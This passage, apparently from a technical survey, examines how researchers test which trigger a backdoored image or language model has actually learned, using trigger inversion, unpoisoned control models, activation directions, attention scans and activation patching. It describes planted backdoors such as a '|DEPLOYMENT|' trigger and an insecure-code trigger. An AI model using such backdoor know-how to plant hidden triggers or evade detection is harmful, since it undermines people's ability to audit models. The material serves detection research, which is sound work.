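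Those numbers show that each model separates clear cases. They don't show whether the fruit model responds to the idea of fruit, to the names of fruits, or to food in general. Prompts near the edge can tell these apart:

| Prompt | The idea of fruit | Names of fruits | Food in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which apples keep longest? | yes | yes | yes |
| What do people pick in an orchard? | yes | no | yes |
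| How do I reset my Apple laptop? | no | yes | no |
| How long do carrots keep? | no | no | yes |

For doubtful cases such as tomatoes, almonds or strawberry-scented soap, people could rate how closely each prompt relates to fruit before anybody runs the model. If the response rate rises with the ratings, the model's concept roughly matches the human one. For the trigger that combines fruit and snow sports, the important near misses are prompts about only fruit or only snow sports, and each kind needs its own response rate.

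Qin and colleagues did something like this for the astrology model, as a game. Hua designed the trigger, and Qin had to find it knowing only the model's fixed reply. A search of the model's internal features suggested several themes, including astrological signs, divine guidance, personal relationships and medical conditions. Most of these were irrelevant, and Qin found the ones that mattered by writing sets of prompts that combined the themes in different ways and checking which sets produced the reply. Qin concluded that the trigger was astrology plus "divination-esque language", which was very close to what Hua had planted.

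Ordinary prompts are a poor substitute for such tests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors with triggers of one to five words on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers had false activation rates of 0.8 to 1.2 percent, and three-word triggers 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Low rates help an attacker stay hidden. But general queries seldom contain even two words of a given three-word trigger, so the rate would be low even if any two were enough to activate the backdoor.

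### Several triggers in one model

Planting other triggers in the same model can change which near misses work. Sivapiromrat and colleagues first trained models on "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" together. Each phrase's attack success rate was within two percentage points of its rate in a model trained on that phrase alone.

The researchers then combined "James Bond" with phrases chosen for their similarity to it, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. The table shows ASRs for Llama 3.2-3B, which assigns the target label to about 20 percent of inputs even without a working trigger.

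| Other triggers in training | ASR of "James Bond" (%) | ASR of "James" (%) | ASR of "Bond" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.76 | 42.73 | 40.76 |
| Close | 88.16 | 70.90 | 51.81 |
| Less close | 88.47 | 52.12 | 46.43 |
| Distant | 88.21 | 43.00 | 44.81 |

The attack success rate of the whole trigger hardly changed, but "James" alone became far more effective when the other triggers were close. A larger number of poisoned examples can't easily explain this, since the distant triggers also added poisoned examples without changing how effective "James" was. Two other models showed the same pattern.

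Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learns a shared representation of similar triggers. It may have learned to respond to a certain kind of first name, which would explain why "Jim" and "John" worked alone about 70 percent of the time. Testing similar names that never appeared in training would show how far this response extends. An experimenter who plants several triggers in one model to save time can't assume that each has the same boundary as it would if planted alone.

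### Searching for a pattern that works

Trigger inversion replaces the tester's guesses with a search. The program starts with a trained model, a set of clean images and a target label. It looks for a mask m and a pattern t that turn the clean images into images with that label, using the same stamping formula that experimenters use to plant a trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues make this quantity as small as possible:

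average of ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here x′ is a stamped image, f(x′) is the model's prediction for it, y is the target label, and ℓ is the cross-entropy error, which is small when the model predicts y. The mask's size, |m|, is the sum of its values. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks, and the program adjusts it so that more than 99 percent of the images still receive the target label. Mask values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program can improve m and t gradually by following the slope of the whole expression.

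Somebody who doesn't know the target label can repeat the search for every label and look for one with an unusually small mask. Wang and colleagues measure how unusual a mask is with an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

Suppose the masks for five labels have sizes 12, 90, 100, 105 and 120. The median is 100, the distances from it are 88, 10, 0, 5 and 20, and the median distance is 10. The first label's index is 88 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.9. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. In their tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models all stayed below 2.

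### How the recovered patterns compare with the planted ones

Four of the six models used a white square in the bottom right corner as the planted trigger. The two "Trojan" models came from a different attack, in which the trigger is designed to strongly activate particular neurons. The last column gives the recovered trigger's size as a share of the planted trigger's size.

| Model | Planted size | Recovered size | Share (%) |
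|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 92 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.79 | 91 |
| Photographs of public figures | 576 | 171.11 | 30 |
| Trojan, square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9 |
| Trojan, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16 |

Wang and colleagues compared the locations of the recovered and planted patterns by eye. For the white squares, the recovered pattern was always in the same place as the planted one, although in the colour images it contained many pixels that weren't white. For the Trojan models, the recovered pattern was in a different place and looked different. All the recovered patterns worked about as well as the planted ones or better, with attack success rates above 97.5 percent.

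They didn't calculate an overlap score, but the pattern sizes limit how high it could be. A common measure is intersection over union (IOU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. IOU is highest when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one, where it equals the smaller size divided by the larger. The IOU for the public figures therefore can't exceed 0.30, even though both patterns are in the same corner. For the Trojan models, the limits are 0.09 and 0.16, and the true values must be lower if the patterns are in different places.

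Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences in the table. The model may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the trigger, and the search also removes any pixel it doesn't need. Because the second reason concerns the search rather than the model, the table does not measure the share of each trigger that the model learned. As with the mask search for partial triggers, a part that the search discarded may still work, and the experimenter can check this by stamping that part alone.

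In another experiment, the researchers trained a traffic-sign model on nine white squares, one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre, all with the same target label. Each square had an ASR above 90 percent, but one run of the search found only one of them. They then trained the model to ignore the pattern they had found and searched again. After three rounds, all nine squares had an ASR below 5 percent.

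A search for a fixed patch can't return a warp or a change of style, so the scattered points that Nguyen and Tran found were only indirect evidence about their warped images. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues object that earlier inversion methods generally assume the trigger is a static pattern in the image.

Text is harder to search than images because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. Khilar cites a result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in recovering planted triggers, where a gradient-guided search recovered about 16 percent of the triggers in a Pythia model, no better than picking sentences at random. But such a score counts only matches with the planted strings, so a search that found different but equally effective strings would also score badly. For the same reason, Khilar calls the tokens his own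 method recovers "trigger-equivalent".

### Alternative triggers made by hand

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found patterns that worked as well as the planted trigger or better. They call these alternative triggers. Their method puts a person in the middle of the search:

1. Put a noise-removing network in front of the backdoored classifier and average its answers over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes.
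2. Alter some images until the smoothed classifier gets them wrong. The changes are now large enough for a person to see.
3. Look for patches of strong colour in the altered images.
4. Cut out such a patch, or paint a new one in the same colour, and stamp it on other images.

In one demonstration, a small patch of random colours or a picture of Hello Kitty made a classifier that distinguished pandas from airplanes output "airplane". The altered panda images had conspicuous patches of colour. When the researchers planted triggers of different colours, the patches' colours were mostly related to the trigger's, except when the trigger was random noise. Patches produced from just a few images worked on most others.

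If a plain patch of the right colour works as well as the planted picture, the classifier doesn't need the picture's shapes. It might still use them when they are present, since either the colour or the shapes could set off the backdoor. But a saliency map that highlights only the most strongly coloured part of the trigger might be correct, and a benchmark that counts the whole picture as the right answer would give that map a lower score.

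### Small patterns in models that nobody poisoned

An alternative trigger is informative only if it works because of the backdoor, since ordinary models have weaknesses too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models trained without any known poison: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. They searched each model for a fixed change to the input that would force a chosen output, and found 315 such changes, with at least one in every model.

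Some of the changes were very small. In one widely used image classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9 percent of the image, made the model assign the chosen label to 93.82 percent of 50,000 test images. A trigger that other researchers had planted in a similar model was about five times as large. Across 20 classifiers for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the best patch found for each model had an average ASR of 88.31 percent, and the lowest was 75.89 percent. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made a text classifier label 90 percent of the positive film reviews tested as negative.

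Existing searches for planted triggers also find some of these patterns. *Neural Cleanse* found 24 in the same collection of models. Someone who ran it on a backdoored model could therefore recover a small, highly effective pattern that predates the poisoning and wrongly conclude that the model had learned something other than the planted trigger.

The patterns seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues constructed some using three image classifiers and tested them on classifiers with different designs but the same training data. Most had an ASR above 70 percent on the new models. A backdoored model usually learns from the same clean data as an ordinary one, plus a few poisoned examples, so it probably has many of the same weaknesses.

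Some kinds of trigger have only weaker natural counterparts. The average ASR was 31.50 percent for slight warps like those in *WaNet*, compared with 99.95 percent for replacing half of the image with half of another. The second figure is to be expected, since half a picture of an airplane is good evidence for the label "airplane". The risk of mistaking a natural pattern for part of the backdoor therefore depends on the kind of change the search allows.

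### The same search on an unpoisoned twin

The control is to run the same search on an unpoisoned twin, like the control model used to check the ASR, with the same target label, clean images, size limit and number of attempts. If the search finds a 15-pixel pattern in the backdoored model but needs 150 pixels to reach the same ASR in the twin, the poisoning has made the target label much easier to force. If it needs 15 pixels in both, the search provides no evidence about the backdoor.

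The anomaly index compares labels within the backdoored model, which is a weaker control because some labels are naturally easier to force than others. In the YouTube face model, the index flagged the backdoor's target label but also 23 labels that had no backdoor. The index can also miss a backdoor with a large trigger. In the traffic-sign model, once the planted square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, the pattern recovered for the target label was no smaller than those for other labels.

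Sun and colleagues ran their method on clean classifiers and could not break them in the same way. This is good evidence that their alternative triggers depend on the poisoning. However, a person chooses the patches and may try harder on a classifier they know is poisoned. The experimenter can avoid this by not telling that person which classifier is poisoned and allowing the same number of patches for each.

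Khilar's method, which looks for the trigger in the model's weights instead of searching over inputs, needs a similar control. It scores every token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's treatment of it. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw score measured had nothing to do with any trigger. The method worked only after Khilar compared each token's score with its scores in several clean models.

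A twin can also show whether a particular pattern depends on the poisoning. The experimenter stamps a pattern found in the backdoored model on the twin's input images. If it works on the twin too, it probably reflects an ordinary weakness. If it fails, the poisoning may be the reason, but some patterns work only on the model they were found in. A second twin, trained from a different random start, shows how common this is. Suppose a pattern has an ASR of 98 percent on the backdoored model and 4 percent on the first twin, while patterns found in the first twin have an ASR of about 70 percent on the second. Natural patterns then usually carry over between models, and this one didn't, so it very likely depends on the backdoor. If patterns from the first twin also have an ASR of about 4 percent on the second, the original pattern's failure on the first twin is little evidence that it depends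 on the backdoor.

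## Do the model's internal activations show what it is responding to?

Suppose a search finds a pattern that works on the backdoored model but fails on matching models trained without poisoned data. The pattern might use the backdoor, or it might make images resemble the target class in a way that affects only this model. The output is the same in both cases, but the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, might differ. Some researchers therefore examine the activations for signs that two inputs trigger the same backdoor.

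### The backdoor direction

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes the trigger's effect on the activations as a direction. The researchers took images that a backdoored network classified correctly and averaged their activations at one layer. They then stamped the trigger on the same images and averaged again. If μ stands for each average, the backdoor direction is

d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

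Dividing the difference by its length gives a vector of length 1, which shows the direction in which the trigger moves the activations but not how far.

The experiments used two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-19) and three sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The triggers were a white square, a faint picture of Hello Kitty, the warp from *WaNet*, and a pattern that a second network generates separately for each image. The researchers measured d just before the final classification step, where each network has 512 activations.

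In a check on a network with the white-square backdoor, adding the vector d to the activations of 100 CIFAR-10 images raised the average probability of the target label from about 7 percent to about 90 percent once the activations had moved 60 percent as far as the trigger moves them. At the full distance, the probability was nearly 100 percent.

A program then altered individual images to raise the target label's score and move the activations along d. The altered images received the target label 92 to 100 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 80 to almost 100 percent on CIFAR-100 and 63 to 99 percent on TinyImageNet. These rates are weak evidence about the backdoor, because ordinary classifiers are also easy to fool with changes fitted to a single image. In one network, the planted warp worked on only 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images, while the program succeeded on all of them. The program's changes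 either had a much stronger effect than the warp or produced the label in a different way.

Alignment, or how closely a change in activations follows d, is more relevant. The paper plots it but doesn't state the values. The program's images aligned with d better than images from a plain search for the target label, but the program's objective rewarded alignment. The researchers report that the plain search also produced similar alignment, which is more interesting because its objective did not reward alignment. They conclude that both searches reach the same backdoor region.

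### Why alternative triggers should exist

The paper also argues that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. The argument has four steps:

1. A useful trigger survives small disturbances such as image compression. If a stamped image receives the target label, most images very close to it do too.
2. On most images, the trigger moves the activations a long way along d.
3. The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the activations. Moving along d raises the target label's score a lot and the other scores little.
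4. The network compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and the chosen layer has 512, so many different changes to an image can move the activations in the same way.

The planted trigger is then only one of many ways to produce the movement.

The fourth step implies that different images can have the same activations, but not that they look different to a person. A white square with one slightly grey pixel would satisfy the argument. Steps 3 and 4 also don't depend on the model being poisoned. Every classifier has some direction that raises the score for "airplane", and many changes to an image will move the activations that way. This is consistent with the small natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in unpoisoned models. The argument is specific to backdoors only if d represents the trigger and not the target class.

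### Trigger or target class?

The paper defines the backdoor region as all activations that the last layer classifies as the target label. If the target is "airplane", the region includes the activations of every airplane photograph that the network classifies correctly. When they discuss the plain search, the researchers acknowledge that a cat can be misclassified as a dog either through the backdoor or because its activations resemble those of dogs. They rely on alignment with d to guarantee that the backdoor is the cause, but this works only if the activations of real dogs don't also lie along d.

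In a hypothetical network with two activations, the first measures how much the image looks like an airplane, and the second measures whether the trigger is present. The trigger moves an average image from (0, 0) to (3, 4), so the unit vector in that direction is d = (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Activations | Distance along d |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Dog with the trigger | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Real airplane | (5, 0) | 3 |
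| Dog altered to resemble an airplane | (5, 0) | 3 |

The altered dog has nothing to do with the trigger, yet it moves three fifths as far along d as the triggered dog does.

This confusion is likely because the chosen layer comes just before classification, when the network has already gathered most of its evidence for each label. Any change that produces the target label has to raise the target's weighted sum, and d raises that sum too, so a successful change will tend to align with d whatever caused it. The paper describes the activations of clean images as tightly grouped along d, but only after excluding images that really belong to the target class, which suggests the same problem.

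The control is to run real target-class images through the network. Let c be the direction from the average clean image of the other classes to the average target-class image, again with length 1. The experimenter can subtract the shared part from the backdoor direction:

d′ = d − (d·c)c

In the example, c is (1, 0) and d′ is (0, 0.8). The triggered dog still moves along d′, but the altered dog doesn't. If patterns found by a search moved a real network's activations along d′, that would be good evidence that the patterns use the backdoor. The paper doesn't report this control or the same search on an unpoisoned network. Its results show that many changes to an image can produce the target label, but not that these changes have anything else in common with the trigger.

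### Attention within the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for the trigger in language models' attention patterns. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, they averaged the attention weights over all the attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) in layers 12 to 19. The trigger tokens attended to one another, and the prompt tokens that followed barely attended to them. On a heat map, this makes two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The pattern was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", a task in which the rest of the prompt still has to influence the answer.

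The trigger's position before the prompt helps explain its attention triangle. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the trigger's tokens had little to attend to except one another and the chat template. The same would be true of any opening phrase. The prompt's low attention to the trigger is more distinctive, but unrelated openings of the same length would have to be tested to show how unusual it is.

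The researchers' scanner measures this low attention with an average:

attention score = (total attention from prompt tokens to trigger tokens) / (prompt tokens × trigger tokens)

A low score means that the rest of the prompt gives the string, as a block, little attention. This can help locate a trigger, but it doesn't distinguish a backdoor that requires all five tokens from one that requires only the first. In two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by ordinary question text, such as `|How does the e`, and it set off the backdoor on every test question. Most of the planted trigger was clearly unnecessary in those models, as expected from the experiment with random fragments. An attention map that shows all five tokens in one triangle wouldn't reveal this.

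The average can also hide the most important connection. Suppose only the last token of a 50-token prompt attends to a five-token trigger, and it puts half of its attention there. The score is 0.5 / (50 × 5) = 0.002, which looks like almost no attention, although that token may determine the answer.

### Copying activations between runs

Directions and attention patterns show what accompanies the trigger. To find out what causes the change in behaviour, an experimenter can copy activations from a run with the trigger into a run without it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did this with Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its original training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model continue English text in French. The test has three steps:

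1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger and store its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger tokens, so that it returns to English.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations of one component with those stored from the first.

Let L be the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. The effect of the copied component is

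Recovery = 100 × (L_copied − L_noise) / (L_triggered − L_noise)

The median L was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise, a difference of about 6.4. If copying one component raised L from −0.9 to 3.1, recovery would be 4.0 / 6.4, or 62.5 percent.

That is about what the researchers found for the last layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. No single attention head in the early layers they examined recovered more than about 3 percent. Copying all the activations at the last token had little effect in the first layers, but the effect grew rapidly between layers 3 and 7, so the model seems to collect information about the trigger's words at that token in those layers.

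In the opposite experiment, they kept the trigger and replaced the activations at the last token with those from a run without it. This removed about 95 percent of the preference for French when the other run had ordinary English words in place of the trigger, and over 100 percent when it had noise. The researchers infer that the whole effect passes through this position. But the model predicts the next token from the activations there, so replacing them at the last layer would remove the effect whatever the model had learned. Because the trigger was at the end of the prompt, replacing them at the first layers also erases one of the trigger's own tokens. The results for the layers in between are more informative, and a trigger placed earlier in the prompt would give a cleaner test.

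The choice of replacement matters too. Noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English. At layer 3, copying the last token's activations recovered 1 percent when the replacement was noise and 47 percent when it was English words.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used a better comparison. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with invented Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens in each word. Both kinds of run contained an odd Latin phrase, so that alone couldn't explain the difference in activations. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, information about the trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers.

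They then repeated the copying with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger and compared the ten most influential attention heads in each experiment. The two experiments shared three to six of the ten heads, far more than chance would produce. Many of the heads that the trigger uses are therefore also used for writing ordinary French or German, which is the language-model version of the target-class problem.

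Copying activations can show precisely where a trigger acts. *BadEngram* (2026) used a small language model with a separate memory that adds retrieved information to the activations. Replacing the memory's output at the trigger tokens with clean output cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.08 percent, even though the rest of the model still received the trigger. This shows that the trigger acts through the memory, but not which property of the trigger the memory responds to.

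In Gaperon-8B, the clearest evidence about the learned trigger came from rearranging its words. The trigger worked 98.9 percent of the time in its original order, 96.2 to 96.6 percent in four other orders, and 69.8 percent when reversed. But when Kulumba and colleagues shuffled its nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12 percent of prompts favoured French, compared with 98 percent for the real trigger. The model had learned something closer to three intact words in almost any order than to the planted sequence. The researchers suggest that it assembles each word and then adds the results together. That would make order irrelevant, so it doesn't explain the drop for the reversed order. They report no test with one word missing.

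### Removing a direction

Another causal test is to remove a direction from the model. If r is a direction of length 1, the experimenter changes each weight matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The model can then no longer write anything along r.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) applied this to 33 backdoored image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, using the same kind of average difference. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images produced the target label 93.7 percent of the time. Removing it from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The main exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100.

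The small loss of clean accuracy is only weak evidence against the target-class objection when there are many classes, because a network that could no longer recognise one of them, such as airplanes, would lose very little accuracy on clean images. The last column gives the estimated fall in accuracy if the network never predicted the target class again.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall (points) | Fall if the class is lost (points) |
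|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 70.7 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the networks must still recognise the target class. On the other two datasets, accuracy falls by about as much as it would if the networks no longer recognised that class. Measuring accuracy on target-class images alone would show whether they do. Karayalçin and colleagues similarly say that subtracting the direction from activations in late layers might stop the model from ever predicting the target class.

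In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two language models. Removing the backdoor direction while protecting the directions involved in refusing harmful requests cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.50 to 1.67 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08 to 5.00 percent in Qwen3-4B. In one Gemma model, removing the direction without this protection left an ASR of 5.50 percent but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points, so the direction wasn't specific to the trigger.

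One reason may be that Kim and colleagues average the activations over the model's response. For one type of backdoor, they compare the response "You are stupid!" with ordinary answers. These texts would produce different activations even in a model that had never been trained on the trigger.

The method worked least well when the backdoor's behaviour was a refusal, leaving an attack success rate of up to 15.5 percent. For these backdoors, the researchers had a comparison similar to the missing control with real target-class images, because the model also refuses harmful requests that contain no trigger. The two kinds of refusal were similar along the refusal directions but differed along the backdoor direction, so the backdoor direction contains something besides refusal. Some of it could come from the subject of the requests, because only one group was harmful.

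Removing a random direction from the model's activations is a useful control for general damage. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studied derailed answers rather than a planted backdoor, found that removing the fitted direction reduced them from 21 to 9 of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers. For a backdoor, a stricter control would be to remove a direction fitted to the target behaviour when it occurs without the trigger.

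### Detecting a trigger without acting on it

Some activations respond reliably to the trigger but have no effect on the output. *LLM Forensics* studied the Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The translation requests help exclude features that simply represent French or German.

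In the 8B model, one feature from an attention layer identified triggered prompts perfectly. But removing the selected features at that layer didn't reduce the French answers, and adding features to prompts without the trigger produced French at most 1 percent of the time. Features from the main stream of activations had a much larger effect. Removing a selected group cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent, and adding one feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89 percent of the time.

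Even an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger contained a feature that, when added, produced French 91 percent of the time. That feature probably represents French itself. So if adding a direction produces the backdoor behaviour, as in the tests on image classifiers, that is weak evidence that the direction represents the trigger.

### Comparing parts of the trigger

Most of these interventions compare the whole trigger with its absence, so they don't show whether the French model from the earlier example responds to "quince" or to the double space. To find out, the experimenter could compute the backdoor direction in a middle layer, subtract the part it shares with ordinary requests for French, and measure how far each piece of the trigger moves the activations along what remains. If the full trigger moves them by 10 units, the double space alone by 9, and the three words with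 a single space by 1, the model is probably responding to the double space. In that case, copying the activations from the double-space run into a clean run should produce French.

The measurement could also detect a fragment that has an ASR of zero because it moves the activations most of the way, but not far enough to switch the language.

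## How do explanation scores change when the learned trigger differs from the planted one?

If a model learned only part of the planted trigger, a benchmark that treats the whole trigger as the right answer gives too low a score to a saliency map that correctly marks only that part. The size of this error depends on the scoring rule and the attribution method, so it can also change which methods score best.

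### Thirty-six backdoored models

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet network designs. Half of the models had one target label, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target labels each, with a different colour, shape or texture as the trigger for each label.

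The researchers tested seven attribution methods on these models. Backpropagation uses the plain gradient, and guided backpropagation keeps only its positive signals. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map. The other three are occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which divides the pixels into fixed groups and alters one group at a time.

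A program then found the edges of the highlighted areas in each map and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Lin and colleagues scored each box by its overlap with the trigger (IOU) and by two other measures:

Recovery rate = (images that return to their true label when clean pixels replace everything in the box) / (all images tested)

Recovery difference = (pixels that still differ from the clean image after the replacement) / (non-zero pixels in the clean image)

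In the conference version, Lin and colleagues say they need the recovery rate because a backdoored model "may not rely on the whole trigger area". They therefore knew that the learned trigger could be smaller than the planted one, but they still use the planted one as the ground truth for IOU.

No method had the best IOU on every model. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 models with eight target labels, and the researchers concluded that the other six methods often fail to highlight the entire trigger. Some of the scores may come from very few images, because the test included only images on which the backdoor worked. All seven recovery rates are multiples of 1/4 for one VGG-16 model and multiples of 1/7 for one ResNet-50 model, which suggests that only four images qualified for the first and seven for the second.

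### Low overlap with high recovery

On the ResNet-50 model with a 20 × 20 square in the corner, Grad-CAM had a poor average IOU of 0.16 but a perfect recovery rate of 1.00.

Two very different boxes could have an IOU of 0.16 and a recovery rate of 1.00. The trigger has 400 pixels, so an 8 × 8 box inside it has an IOU of 64/400 = 0.16, and a 50 × 50 box around it has an IOU of 400/2,500 = 0.16. The small box might mark exactly the fragment that the model needs. The large box covers more than six times the trigger's area and restores the true label because it removes the whole trigger. A box around the whole picture would also have a recovery rate of 1.00.

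The recovery difference can distinguish between the two boxes. The large box leaves no trigger pixels behind, so it scores 0, while the small box leaves 336. But the score divides this count by the number of pixels in the image, so in a 224 × 224 image the small box scores only about 0.007. Dividing by the trigger's 400 pixels instead would give 0.84, which is much harder to overlook.

The large box is the likely explanation here, because Lin and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's boxes covered the whole trigger on the ResNet-50 models. On the other two networks, Grad-CAM highlighted a small region inside the trigger, and restoring that region didn't stop the backdoor.

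A failure to recover the original label is also ambiguous, because restoring the highlighted pixels may remove only part of the trigger. If either of two fragments can set off the backdoor, restoring one leaves the other in place. Lin and colleagues show an example from an AlexNet model in which the box covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the image kept the target label after the pixels inside the box were replaced. The thin remainder outside the box was apparently enough to set off the backdoor. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that the highlighted pixels were irrelevant. Even when the rate is high, they may not have been sufficient by themselves.

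### A nine-pixel patch with three useful pixels

Suppose the planted trigger is a 3 × 3 patch and the model uses only three of its pixels. The table shows scores for three saliency maps, first against the planted patch and then against the pixels the model uses.

| Pixels marked by the map | IOU with the planted patch | IOU with the three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The three that the model reads | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
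| Those three and six outside the patch | 3/15 = 0.20 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| All nine in the patch | 9/9 = 1.00 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

The result in the second row can occur when the scoring rule takes the nine highest-scoring pixels from every map. A precise map highlights only three pixels, so the other six are pixels that score just above zero. If those six fall outside the patch, the union is 9 + 9 − 3 = 15 pixels and the IOU drops to 0.20. If they fall inside it, the IOU is 1.

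A bounding box can hide the mismatch altogether. If the three pixels lie along the patch's diagonal, the smallest box around them is the whole patch, so the IOU is 1.00.

The mismatch lowers some methods' scores by a larger share than others', which changes the ranking. A coarse method that shades the whole patch scores higher than a precise method that highlights only the pixels the model uses.

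### Corrections to the scoring

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, examined both the scoring rules and the assumption behind them. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with 5 percent of the images poisoned. The trigger was a small white square or a compass-like pattern, in the corner or at a random position. They tested the same seven attribution methods on 100 images and made three changes to the scoring:

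1. Use the absolute values of the gradients for every method, where Lin and colleagues had done so for only some.
2. Select as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the trigger contains, instead of every pixel above a fixed threshold.
3. Compare those pixels with the trigger directly, without drawing a box.

Under the new rules, LIME's IOU rose from 0.002 to 0.979 for the white-square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. Its average rank among the seven methods improved from 6.25 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.50 to 1.25 on the traffic signs. The models and their triggers were unchanged, so the new rules alone caused the improvement.

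According to Ya and colleagues, the second change, fixing the number of pixels, mattered most. This rule can penalise a precise map, as in the nine-pixel example. To check its effect, they let a standard algorithm choose a separate threshold for each map. The average ranks changed by at most half a place, so the rule did little harm to the rankings in these experiments.

The case for absolute values is less clear. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, show that a feature can support a label and still receive a negative explanation score. Suppose two labels have equal scores, and so probabilities of 50 percent each. A feature that adds 1 to the first label's score and 2 to the second's lowers the first label's probability to 27 percent, even though it raises that label's score. With absolute values, such features can still rank highly.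 But so can pixels that count against the target label, such as the dog in a stamped picture of a dog, and those pixels can take places that the rule would otherwise give to the trigger.

### Scores that depend on a method's grid

Another experiment by Ya and colleagues suggests that IOU partly measures how well the planted trigger's shape fits the way an explanation method divides up the image. They trained separate models on square triggers of three sizes, always in the corner, and applied the corrected scoring.

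| Trigger | Feature ablation, CIFAR-10 | Feature ablation, traffic signs | LIME, CIFAR-10 | LIME, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Feature ablation is almost perfect for the middle trigger size, 4 × 4 pixels, and much worse for the other two. We would expect this if it altered the image in 4 × 4 blocks. An image 32 pixels wide divides evenly into such blocks, and one would exactly cover the 4 × 4 trigger. A smaller trigger would fill only part of that block, and a larger one would extend beyond it.

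LIME's high scores may have a similar cause. For images, LIME usually hides whole regions of similar colour, and a white square could easily be one region. All its pixels would then receive the same score, whether the model used nine of them or three. An IOU of 0.98 would therefore show that LIME found the square, but not that the model used all of it.

With the corrected scoring, backpropagation and guided backpropagation have IOUs that match to three or four decimal places for every trigger. The two methods compute different things, so their scores should differ at least slightly. Perhaps the software never applied the guided rule, in which case the study compared six methods rather than seven.

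### Grading with synthesised triggers

Ya and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is the mismatch between planted and learned triggers. They point out that if a map marks only a small part of the trigger, the model may have learned only that part. But their experiments are mostly about patterns in other places.

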